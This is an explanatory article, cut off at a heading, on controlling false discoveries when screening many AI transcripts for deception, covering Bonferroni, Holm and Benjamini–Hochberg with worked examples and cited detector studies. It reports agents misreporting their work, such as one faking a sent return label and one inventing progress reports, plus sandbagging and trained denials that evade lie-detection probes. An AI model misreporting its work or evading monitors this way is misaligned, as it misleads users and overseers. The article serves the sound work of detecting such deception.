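# Controlling false discoveries when screening many AI model outputs for signs of deception

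## What a mass screen for deception produces, and why most leads can be false

A mass screen for deception is an automatic search through a large body of material from an AI model for the few places where the model misled someone. Companies that build language models run such searches over their own traffic, and outside auditors run them over the models they examine. A program called a detector scores every item for how suspicious it looks, and people or stronger programs then examine the highest-scoring items. The main difficulty is that when deception is rare, even a small rate of mistakes on ordinary items can produce more false alarms than there are real cases to find, as can happen when doctors test healthy people for a rare disease. Multiple testing, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, provides methods for keeping false alarms within a limit that the searcher sets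 in advance.

Searches on this scale already happen. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations that covered 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including models lying about their tools. On its alignment blog, OpenAI also reports using AI judges to search millions of conversations for ones that deserve a closer look. Besides live traffic, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed test suites, monitoring during training, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

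### Items, leads and findings

An item is whatever the screen tests once. Most often it is a transcript, which records one model run's prompts, outputs, tool calls and any visible reasoning. For example, the screen might check a shopping agent's transcript for a refund that the agent reported but never obtained. An item can also be a prompt, such as an exam question that auditors ask first neutrally and then with a hint towards a wrong answer, to see whether the model abandons what it believes. It can be a behaviour, such as "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a model using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The screen then tests whether a new model does this more often than the old one. Or it can be a neuron or feature inside the model, such as one that becomes more active when the model denies something it knows. Many such features come from a sparse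 autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's internal activity with few active units.

An item the screen selects is a lead. It becomes a finding only after somebody has established what happened, which takes more resource-intensive tools than the detector. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a sequence for the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal state and need little compute. These are followed by a model that reviews the transcript, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

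### Deception or error

In one task from *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated applications (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the forwarding fails because the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user that it had failed. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

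The first agent made no misleading report, so a screen should not flag its transcript, however badly the task went. Zhang and colleagues count a report as deceptive when it materially misleads the user, whether or not the agent intended it to. The report can do this in three ways: by making a false claim that the execution record contradicts, by omitting a known fact that it should have disclosed, or by using evasive wording about a problem the agent had already seen. They judge what the agent knew by timing, so if a tool returns an error at one turn, the agent counts as knowing about it from the next turn on.

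Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and exclude statements that are true but misleading. An agent that doesn't mention a failed payment, but says nothing untrue, is deceptive by the first definition but not by theirs. Whoever runs a screen has to pick a definition beforehand, because it determines how many of the outputs being screened count as deceptive.

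It is also hard to establish what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to call the sky green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise; it may have come to believe the claim, or it may be repeating it by reflex. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first labelled an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said under neutral questioning. A second model, given the full facts, then reviewed these candidate lies to remove borderline cases, and about 25% of the labels changed. Some apparent deception in test data is therefore probably confusion, as will be some of the "confirmed" leads in a real screen.

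### One million transcripts

Suppose an auditor has 1,000,000 transcripts and the model deceived its user in 100 of them. The base rate, the fraction of transcripts that are truly deceptive, is then 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the scores of innocent transcripts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of deceptive transcripts are normally distributed with mean 4 and the same standard deviation.

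This is a very good detector. It scores a randomly chosen deceptive transcript above a randomly chosen innocent one 99.8% of the time. Researchers call this probability the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

The null hypothesis, or null, is the precise statement of what "nothing suspicious" means for an item, which here is that the transcript's score came from the innocent curve. When the null is true, the probability that a p-value falls at or below any level *a* is at most *a*. Here the p-value is the share of the innocent curve at or above the transcript's score. A real auditor does not know this curve and has to estimate it from transcripts believed to be innocent. A score of 2.33 has a p-value of 0.01, and a score of 4 has one of about 0.00003.

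Suppose the auditor selects every transcript with a p-value of 0.01 or less. By construction, 1% of the 999,900 innocent transcripts, or 9,999, will pass. This 1% is the detector's false-positive rate. Since 95.3% of the deceptive curve lies above the cutoff of 2.33, about 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts will also pass. That percentage is the screen's power, called recall in the literature on detectors.

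| | Not selected | Selected (leads) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent (null true) | 989,901 | 9,999 | 999,900 |
| Deceptive (null false) | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 989,906 | 10,094 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the ten thousand transcripts on the auditor's list contain real deception, even though the detector performs as well as could be expected at this cut-off.

Three error rates are based on the middle column. V is the number of false leads (9,999 here), and R is the total number of leads (10,094).

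- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1, meaning that the screen produces any false lead at all. With 999,900 innocent transcripts each running a 1% risk, it is 1 for all practical purposes.
- The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V divided by R in one particular screen, counted as zero if there are no leads. Here it is 99.1%.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of the false discovery proportion over repetitions of the screen.

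The FDP and the FDR are easy to confuse. The FDP describes a single screen, and the auditor doesn't know its value until somebody has checked the leads. The FDR describes the procedure, as the average FDP over repeated screens. A procedure with an FDR of 10% might produce one false lead in ten every time, or it might produce no false leads in nine screens and only false leads in the tenth. If the model never deceived anyone, every lead is false, so the FDP is 1 whenever the screen selects anything, and the FDR equals the FWER.

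A p-value is the probability that an innocent transcript would score at least as high as the one observed, but people often read it as the probability that the observed transcript is innocent. Of the million transcripts, about 32 innocent ones and 50 deceptive ones score 4 or higher. Nearly four in ten of these high-scoring transcripts are therefore innocent, even though a score of 4 has a p-value of about 0.00003, which looks like near-certainty of deception.

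### The false share depends on the base rate

Nothing in this arithmetic requires a million transcripts. Let *b* be the base rate, *a* the false-positive rate and *w* the power. Out of every item screened, a fraction 1 − *b* is innocent, and a share *a* of those become false leads. A fraction *b* is deceptive, and a share *w* of those become true leads. So:

false share of leads = *a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *wb*]

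This calculation approximates the FDR, because it divides one average by another, while the FDR is an average of ratios. The difference is negligible with ten thousand leads but would not be with three.

It is often easier to work with odds. The number of true leads for each false one is

[*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*w* / *a*]

The first factor is the odds that a transcript is deceptive before screening, and the second is how much a flag from the detector multiplies those odds. For the million transcripts, they are 1/9,999 and about 95, which gives about one true lead for every 105 false ones. A flag is strong evidence of deception, but most leads are still false because so few of the transcripts are deceptive.

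The same detector with the same 1% false-positive rate gives very different lists as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | False share of leads |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

Published tests of lie detectors tend to fall near the top of this table. For instance, Hopkins and colleagues evaluated their detectors on data that was half lies and half truths. This is a sensible way to measure how well a detector ranks items, but we can learn very little from it about the list the detector would produce from ordinary traffic.

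Deception is probably rare in ordinary traffic, though how rare is unclear. Even under pressures designed to tempt agents into misreporting, Zhang and colleagues found no deception in the Claude Opus 5 runs on which their AI judge reached a verdict, and little in the GPT-6 Astra runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of the nine models. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. OpenAI uses the same rate to illustrate the accuracy of its forecasts of how often a behaviour will occur, which had a median error of a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would hardly matter here. If deception were 1.5 times as common as assumed, 98.6% of leads would be false, and if it were less common by the same factor, 99.4% would be.

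Weak signals raise the share of true leads even less. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. That makes mood a reasonable guide to where to look first, but if the usual rate of violations is 1 in 10,000, only about 2 in 10,000 of the conversations flagged this way would contain one.

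For half of the leads to be real, the false-positive rate must be about as small as the base rate times the power. Here that means no more than about 1 in 10,000, even for a detector that catches every deceptive transcript. The auditor of the million transcripts can get there by raising the cut-off from 2.33 to about 3.87, which lowers the false-positive rate to roughly 1 in 18,000 and leaves about 55 false leads and 55 true ones. The higher cut-off misses 40 deceptive transcripts that the lower one would have caught.

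### How good published detectors are

The imaginary detector closely resembles published ones. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, on examples where the prompt told the model either to be honest or to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes, and Cooney and colleagues cite a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the imaginary detector's 95%.

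Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method as described averages the scores of all the tokens (word fragments) in a response, then sets the threshold so that 1% of innocent responses score above it. The code instead set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the responses. When they set the threshold as described, recall fell to 73.2%.

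To interpret a false-positive rate, readers need to know what it is a percentage of, which is easy to get wrong. If a detector checks an agent at every step and has a 1% false-positive rate per step, a 16-step run with no deception has about a 15% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming the steps are independent.

Probes did much worse when later tests moved from lies that a prompt requests to lies that training instils. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in November 2025, covers both kinds. According to Cooney and colleagues, these probes scored near chance on it in many settings, as did an older method that asks the model unrelated follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues then built 13 "model organisms", models trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. On these, the linear probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its recall and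 its success rate on honest answers) was 0.52, against 0.85 for prompted lies. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, the level for which they had set the threshold, recall was about 5%. Some of the earlier bad results may be due to the test material, since Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most existing model organisms believe the opposite of what they say. The probe still failed on their own organisms, which were meant to fix that problem.

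Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also report false positives on plainly non-deceptive responses and conclude that auditors should match the probe to the type of deception they fear. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites two studies with average AUROCs below 0.4. An AUROC below 0.5 means that innocent items tend to score higher than deceptive ones, so an auditor who reviewed the highest-scoring transcripts first would do worse than one who chose transcripts at random.

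Hollinsworth and colleagues report the most encouraging recent results, from larger probes trained on about 153,000 labelled transcripts. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on the long agent runs of the SHADE-Arena benchmark, where some agents secretly pursue a second task. They also trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system prompt marked the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials at the same false-positive rate, which is no better than random selection. They suggest that the model in its free-tier persona may not believe it has the hidden goal, in which case its denials were not lies. They also warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

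A high AUROC does not guarantee good recall at a strict cut-off. Zhang and colleagues tested one probe with an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall was only 18.9% at a 1% false-positive rate and 56.8% at 2%. If its scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, as in the imaginary screen, recall at 1% would have been around 71%. AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, so a small group of innocent transcripts with very high scores barely changes it, but in a mass screen those transcripts will be most of what the auditor sees.

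Applying these figures to the million-transcript screen gives the following lists, on the generous assumption that each detector would do as well on ordinary traffic as on its test.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | True leads | False leads | Real share of leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 96 | 9,999 | 0.95% |
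| The same probe, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 9,999 | 0.73% |
| Probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues, enterprise denials | 94% | 2% | 94 | 19,998 | 0.47% |
| Probe of Zhang and colleagues, looser cut-off | 56.8% | 2% | 57 | 19,998 | 0.28% |
| Probe of Zhang and colleagues, stricter cut-off | 18.9% | 1% | 19 | 9,999 | 0.19% |

Whether the first probe's recall is 96% or 73% is disputed. The difference matters a great deal for catching deception, but it has almost no effect on the share of leads that are true. Better recall can add at most a few dozen true leads, because there are only 100 to find, while the false leads number in the thousands and only a lower false-positive rate removes them.

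### Missed deception

FWER, FDP and FDR all concern false leads, and none of them limits how many deceptive items the screen misses (the 5 in the lower left of the table of selections). A screen that selects nothing has an FWER and an FDR of zero but misses all 100 deceptive items.

The number of deceptive outputs a screen misses depends on its power, which an auditor can measure only on deceptive examples already found or built. Hopkins and colleagues found that sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, was nearly impossible to detect with detectors trained on other kinds of lie. A screen using such a detector could keep its false discovery rate at 5% and still miss every case of sandbagging. Some deception will also be too rare to appear in the outputs screened. OpenAI says its own method can detect behaviours down to a rate of about once in 200,000 messages, and that a run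 of a million conversations would probably not turn up a one-in-ten-million failure.

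## Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg: choosing a cut-off for many tests

An auditor who knew that 100 of the million transcripts were deceptive, and how deceptive transcripts score, could calculate that a cut-off of 3.87 makes half of the leads real. In practice, auditors know neither, so they need a rule that sets the cut-off from the p-values alone and limits false leads whatever the base rate. The two standard rules are the Bonferroni correction, which limits the family-wise error rate (the chance of any false lead), and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, or BH, which limits the false discovery rate (the average share of leads that are false). Both require valid p-values, so we assume for now that the auditor knows the curve of innocent scores exactly.

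### Bonferroni and Holm

Suppose an auditor tests *m* items and wants the probability of one or more false leads to be at most α. The Bonferroni correction selects every item whose p-value is at most α/*m*. With ten items and α = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.005.

The proof takes two lines. Each innocent item has a probability of at most α/*m* of falling below the cut-off, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound, or Boole's inequality). So if *m*₀ of the items are innocent:

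P(any false lead) ≤ *m*₀ × α/*m* ≤ α

The union bound holds however the events are related, so Bonferroni works even if many of the transcripts are near-copies of one another.

In *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, Holm (1979) improved on Bonferroni without weakening its control of false positives. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold and selects everything before it.

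To see why this is safe, suppose that every innocent p-value lies above α/*m*₀, which by the union bound happens with probability at least 1 − α. When the auditor reaches the first innocent item, all the selections so far are deceptive, so at least *m*₀ items remain and the threshold is at most α/*m*₀. The innocent item's p-value is above that threshold, so the auditor stops without having selected any innocent items.

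Holm's procedure never selects fewer items than Bonferroni. In Holm's example of ten tests, four have true nulls, four have very strong signals and two have moderate ones. Bonferroni finds both moderate signals 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure finds both 57% of the time. Holm's procedure does better because it divides α by the number of tests not yet selected, so selecting the strong signals loosens the cut-off for the moderate ones. In a mass screen, there are too few strong signals for this to matter. After nine selections from a million transcripts, for example, the auditor divides α by 999,991 instead of 1,000,000.

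### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often don't need to rule out every error, and that a false lead does less harm on a long list than on a short one. Their procedure limits the FDR to a level *q* that the auditor chooses beforehand:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. For each rank *i*, calculate *iq*/*m*. These values form a rising straight line.
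3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is on or below the line.
4. Select that item and every item with a smaller p-value. If no p-value is on or below the line, select nothing.

The line comes from a rough estimate of the share of leads that are false. If the auditor selects every item with a p-value of *t* or less, at most *mt* innocent items will pass on average. If *R* items pass, *mt*/*R* is a conservative estimate of the false share. When *t* is the p-value at rank *i*, *R* equals *i*, so the estimate is at most *q* exactly when that p-value is at most *iq*/*m*. BH therefore uses the highest cut-off at which the estimated false share is at most *q*.

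The auditor has now used the same p-values to choose the cut-off and to estimate the error, which usually makes the estimate too low. Here, the procedure still controls the false discovery rate if the p-values are independent. Benjamini and Hochberg proved this by induction on the number of tests, but it can be proved more briefly by considering one innocent item at a time.

Take an innocent item, and let *K* be the number of leads BH would produce if that item's p-value were zero. *K* depends only on the other items. BH selects the item exactly when its actual p-value is at most *Kq*/*m*, and the list then has *K* leads, because lowering the p-value of an item already on the list does not change the list's length. The item adds 1/*K* to the false discovery proportion if BH selects it and nothing otherwise. Since its p-value is independent of the others, the probability of selection is at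 most *Kq*/*m*, whatever *K* is. Its average contribution is therefore at most

(*Kq*/*m*) × (1/*K*) = *q*/*m*

Adding this up over the *m*₀ innocent items gives an FDR of at most *q* × *m*₀/*m*, which is never more than *q*.

BH controls the false discovery rate when the innocent items' p-values are independent of one another and of the deceptive items' p-values. The deceptive items' p-values can depend on each other in any way. BH also works under some kinds of dependence between innocent items, and the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction works under every kind.

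The limit applies to the average over many screens. Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* reports 1,000 simulated screens of 3,000 independent tests each, in which 95% of the nulls were true and *q* was 0.1. The share of selections that were false averaged 0.095 (0.95 × 0.1), with a standard deviation of 0.038. An auditor who ran one of these screens could easily have had 6% or 13% false leads.

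### Ten p-values by hand

Suppose a small screen of ten transcripts gives the p-values below.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold, α = 0.05 | BH line, *q* = 0.1 | On or below the BH line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.0071 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.0100 | 0.06 | No |
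| 7 | 0.21 | 0.0125 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.0167 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.0250 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.0500 | 0.10 | No |

Bonferroni at 0.05 selects the two transcripts with p-values below 0.005. Holm's procedure selects the same two, since the next smallest p-value, 0.012, is above its threshold of 0.0063.

BH at 0.1 selects five leads. The highest rank with a p-value on or below its line is 5, so the list includes every p-value up to 0.045, even 0.042, which is above its own line. Stopping at the first "No" in the table, as in Holm's procedure, would give only three leads.

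Including 0.042 makes sense when we consider the list as a whole. A cut-off of 0.042 would let through at most 0.42 innocent transcripts on average, so with four leads the estimated false share would be 10.5%, just over the limit. Moving the cut-off to 0.045 raises that bound only to 0.45 but adds a fifth lead, so the estimate falls to 9%.

Whether BH selects a transcript therefore depends partly on the p-values of the other transcripts. If the p-value of 0.045 had been 0.06, BH would have selected only three transcripts, excluding the one at 0.042 even though nothing about that transcript had changed.

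An auditor who plants known deceptive transcripts in a screen to check that the detector is working should remove them before running BH. Adding ten of them, all with p-values near zero, would raise the highest p-value that BH accepts from 0.05 to 0.075. The FDR of the whole list would still be at most 10%, but all of the false leads would be among the transcripts the auditor hadn't planted, where they would make up a larger share.

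### The million transcripts

The table gives the approximate average result of each rule on the screen of a million transcripts, 100 of them deceptive.

| Rule | p-value cut-off | Score cut-off | True leads | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 95 | 9,999 |
| Bonferroni, α = 0.05 | 0.00000005 | 5.33 | 9 | 0.05 |
| BH, *q* = 0.05 | 0.0000013 | 4.70 | 24 | 1.3 |
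| BH, *q* = 0.1 | 0.0000034 | 4.50 | 31 | 3.4 |
| BH, *q* = 0.2 | 0.0000098 | 4.27 | 39 | 10 |
| BH, *q* = 0.5 | 0.000055 | 3.87 | 55 | 55 |

Bonferroni selects about nine transcripts, probably with no false positives, but it misses 91 of the 100 deceptive ones. BH at *q* = 0.1 finds more than three times as many deceptive transcripts, and three or four of the 34 or so it selects are false positives. At *q* = 0.5, BH gives the cut-off of 3.87 without needing the base rate as an input.

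The gap in power widens as the screen grows. If the auditor collected ten million transcripts, 1,000 of them deceptive, Bonferroni would require a p-value ten times smaller, and its power would fall from 9% to about 4%. BH would keep the same cut-off and still find 31%, because the expected false leads and the true leads would both grow tenfold. BH becomes stricter when deception is rarer. If only one of the original million transcripts were deceptive, BH at 0.1 would usually select it only if its p-value were 0.0000001 or less, which is the Bonferroni cut-off for α = 0.1.

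Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg set the cut-off at different points on the same trade-off between false leads and missed deception, but neither improves the detector itself. With this detector, no cut-off finds most of the deceptive transcripts while keeping the share of false leads among flagged transcripts at 10%.

### Accusations and review queues

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to publish transcripts that it says show a named company's model lying to its users. The company needs to refute only one to cast doubt on the rest, so the evaluator should limit the FWER. With Bonferroni, there is about a 5% chance that any of the published transcripts contains no lie. If the evaluator published the BH list instead, the chance that all 34 transcripts contained lies would be only about 3%.

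That level of caution is wasteful for a review queue. Three or four false leads take reviewers some time to check, but the reviewers also get 22 more deceptive transcripts than they would with Bonferroni. Benjamini and Hochberg recommended the FDR for similar screening problems, such as finding chemicals that might become drugs. They wanted as many candidates as possible without so many false ones that they would burden the follow-up work.

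The FDR is a poor basis for a claim about any one lead, and even Benjamini and Hochberg seem to have used it that way. They reanalysed a trial of heart-attack treatments that had made 15 comparisons without any correction. At 0.05, Bonferroni kept three of these and BH kept four. The additional one was a reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095, and they concluded that the claim about deaths now had appropriate support. But the 5% limit applies to the four comparisons together, and the evidence for a reduction in deaths was the weakest of the four.

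It takes less evidence to conclude that the model deceived someone than to conclude that a particular output is deceptive. If the model never deceived anyone, the FDR equals the FWER, so BH at 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of flagging any outputs. Even one flagged output is therefore reasonable evidence that the model deceived someone, though it may not be clear whom.

An auditor can use BH to select outputs for review, have people investigate each one, and publish only the cases they confirm. Any accusation is then based on the investigation rather than on a p-value. The level *q* should depend on how much reviewing the auditor can do. According to *False Discovery Rate Control*, statisticians have not agreed on a standard value, though 0.1 is popular.

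### Estimating the innocent fraction

BH limits the FDR to *q* times the fraction of items that are innocent. If half the items are deceptive, an auditor who sets *q* to 10% gets an FDR of at most 5%, but misses some deceptive items that a looser cut-off would catch. *A direct approach to false discovery rates* (Storey, 2002) proposed estimating the innocent fraction from the p-values and using it to loosen the cut-off.

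Innocent p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while deceptive ones cluster near 0. Nearly all of the p-values above some point λ, such as 0.5, should therefore be innocent, and they should make up a share 1 − λ of all the innocent ones. This gives:

estimated innocent fraction = (number of p-values above λ) / [(1 − λ)*m*]

The auditor then runs BH at level *q* divided by this estimate. Two of the ten p-values worked by hand are above 0.5, so the estimate is 2 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.4, and BH runs at 0.25 instead of 0.1. It now selects six transcripts, adding the one at 0.09. However, an estimate based on only two p-values is unreliable. If the p-value of 0.40 had been 0.51, the estimate would have been 0.6.

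Storey's method improves most on Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) when many null hypotheses are false. Storey simulated 1,000 tests at a time and compared the two methods at matched error rates. When 10% of the nulls were true, his method found 37% of the real effects and BH found 7%. When 90% were true, his method found 37% and BH found 34%.

In the million-transcript screen, estimating the innocent fraction would gain almost nothing. The true fraction is 0.9999, so even a perfect estimate would only raise the level from 0.1 to 0.10001. The estimate is also far too noisy to be useful. About half a million p-values will be above 0.5, give or take 500, so the estimated fraction has a standard error of about 0.001, ten times the base rate of deception. The auditor couldn't use it to tell a model that deceived 100 users from one that deceived nobody.

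Sometimes the estimate will exceed 1 and make the cut-off slightly stricter than plain BH. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, points out that methods of this type tend to lose power when most nulls are true. Goeman's alternative, "closed BH", uses a measure of evidence called e-values and never selects fewer items than BH. On one standard dataset of 4,289 tests, closed BH selected 1,214 items at the 0.1 level, compared with 1,139 for BH. But it uses the same slack as Storey's method, and a screen for rare deception has hardly any. Both methods are better suited to comparing two models on a few dozen behaviours, half of which might really have changed.

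### Weighting items by prior information

BH treats all items alike, but auditors often have some idea where deception is more likely. One possible clue is the user's mood. Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that violations are about twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsens. AI judges looked for such conversations and reasoned about whether ChatGPT had caused the change. In one of them, the assistant kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and made up progress reports while the user waited for hours.

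Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, describe how to use this sort of information without losing control of the FDR. The auditor gives each item a weight, with the weights averaging 1, then divides each p-value by its item's weight and runs BH on the results. An item with a weight of 2 can get onto the list with a p-value twice as high as it would otherwise need. The proof for ordinary BH still works almost unchanged. An innocent item with weight *w* contributes at most *wq*/*m* to the FDR, and since the weights add up to *m*, the total is still at most *q*. Weights also work with Bonferroni, where the cut-off for each item becomes *w*α/*m*.

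Suppose that mood worsens in 10% of the million transcripts, and that deception, like rule violations in general, is twice as common in these as in the rest. Weights of 1.82 for these transcripts and 0.91 for the rest have a 2:1 ratio and average 1. BH at 0.1 finds 31.2 deceptive transcripts on average with these weights, compared with 30.9 without them.

A stronger clue, such as a tool error, would help much more. Some deception consists of covering up a failed tool call, as with the unreadable return label. Suppose that 1% of transcripts contain a tool error and that these include half of all the deceptive ones. If the auditor gives these transcripts a weight of 20 and the others about 0.81, BH finds about 47 deceptive transcripts instead of 31, along with about five innocent ones. If deception is actually no more common after tool errors, the same weights reduce the number found only to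 about 29. In simulations, Genovese and colleagues similarly found that good weights raised power substantially, while bad ones lowered it only a little as long as they weren't too large.

The auditor has to fix the weights before seeing the p-values, and among innocent items the weights must be unrelated to the p-values. The second condition could easily fail with a clue like mood, because Sheahan's judges assessed both the user's mood and the model's conduct. If one judge supplied both the weight and the suspicion score, an angry user might make an innocent conversation look more suspicious and also give it a more lenient cut-off, and the FDR could then exceed *q*. It would be safer to have a separate model rate the mood from the user's messages alone, and then check that innocent conversations with angry users score no higher than other innocent ones. The overlap also casts some doubt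 on the doubling, since a judge that has just rated a user as unhappy may be more likely to flag the model's conduct.

### Reporting a correction

Sheahan also compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and stated in a footnote to the comparison that all reported results "survived corrections for multiple comparisons". The footnote gives a significance threshold of 0.05 but not the name of the correction or the number of tests, so readers cannot tell whether the correction limited the chance of any false result or only the average share of false ones.

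The choice of cut-off can make a large difference to what counts as a result. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested which of ten properties of questions were associated with errors by Claude Haiku 4.5. One property was the number of tables the model had to search for an answer. BH at 0.05 selected two of the ten. Three passed a rule that limits the FWER by comparing each difference in error rates with the largest one that arises when the errors are shuffled. Testing each property at 0.05 without correction selected four, and BH at 0.1 selected six.

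A corrected analysis can select more items than an uncorrected one. When BH at 0.1 selects six items out of ten, it accepts p-values of up to 0.06, so a result can survive the correction for multiple comparisons and still fail an ordinary significance test at 0.05.

Whether a result passes also depends on the number of tests. A p-value of 0.004 passes Bonferroni at 0.05 if the researchers ran 10 tests but not if they ran 20. The count has to include the tests that found nothing, so an auditor who checked a million transcripts for each of 20 behaviours would have run 20 million tests.

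Other recent studies of AI models report this properly in a sentence or two. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which examines whether training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely, states that it applied BH at a level of 0.05 to 23 hypotheses. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an AI agent in a randomised trial, says that the researchers chose BH for every family of tests before they looked at the relevant data. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of automated auditors, says which comparisons have a Holm correction and marks a table that has none. These details also let readers work out how much the correction covers. The study corrects for two comparisons within each of the three behaviours it reports on, so if the limit for each behaviour is 5%, the chance of at least one false result across all three could be as high as 15%.

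For a screen of transcripts, the report should name the procedure and its level, say what counted as one test and how many there were, and say whether the auditor settled all of this beforehand. It should also list any weights the auditor used and say where they came from. Publishing the uncorrected p-values would let readers apply a different rule.

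## Choosing the null hypothesis for transcripts, prompts and neurons

BH limits the share of leads whose null hypothesis is true, whatever that hypothesis is. If the null for every transcript is "this resembles average traffic", then at a level of 0.1 about nine in ten leads will really differ from average traffic, but possibly none of them will contain deception. Rejecting a null supports only its opposite, so an auditor who wants a list of probable deceptions needs a null whose opposite is as close as possible to "the model deceived someone".

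### Transcripts

In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes on falsehoods that deceive nobody. They had a model answer sarcastically, play a game of giving only wrong answers, or recite an actor's line containing a made-up excuse. They labelled all these responses honest because everyone involved could see the statements were false. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of them as deceptive.

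Few users ask for sarcasm or a rehearsal, so transcripts of these requests differ from average traffic. Rejecting the average-traffic null for them is correct, but it is not evidence of deception. A better null is that the transcript resembles innocent transcripts of the same task, because the auditor would then not pursue a rehearsal that looks like other rehearsals.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 10,000 of the million transcripts are honest fiction writing, and that these score 2 points higher on average than other innocent transcripts. All 100 deceptive transcripts come from other tasks. There are three ways for the auditor to proceed:

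| Innocent scores used for the null | Score cut-off | True leads | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 4.5 | 31 | 65 |
| All tasks together, BH at 0.1 | 6.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Each task separately | 4.5 (fiction: 6.5) | 31 | 3.4 |

With a null based on ordinary tasks, 62 of the 65 false leads come from fiction. Pooling all the tasks makes the p-values valid for a transcript drawn at random, so BH keeps the false discovery rate within its limit. However, the high-scoring fiction raises the cut-off for everything else, and the screen misses 98 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. Using a separate null for each type of task avoids both problems.

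For each task, the same-task null needs a reference set of transcripts believed to be innocent, and that belief has to be correct. If a shopping agent invents refunds in a third of its refund tasks and the auditor uses those transcripts as the reference set, an invented refund will look normal. Even when the reference set is innocent, a transcript can be unusual for a harmless reason, such as being five times the normal length.

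Which transcripts count as innocent depends on the definition of deception. In one test, Gupta and colleagues had the model play a medieval peasant with false beliefs about the world and labelled its answers honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model's default assistant persona believes, even when the model is playing a character, because users see the same false content either way. Under that definition, the peasant's false answers are lies. One of the two probes flagged 96% of the peasant's answers and the other flagged 4%, so the first probe's false-positive rate would depend heavily on which definition the auditor adopted.

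### Prompts

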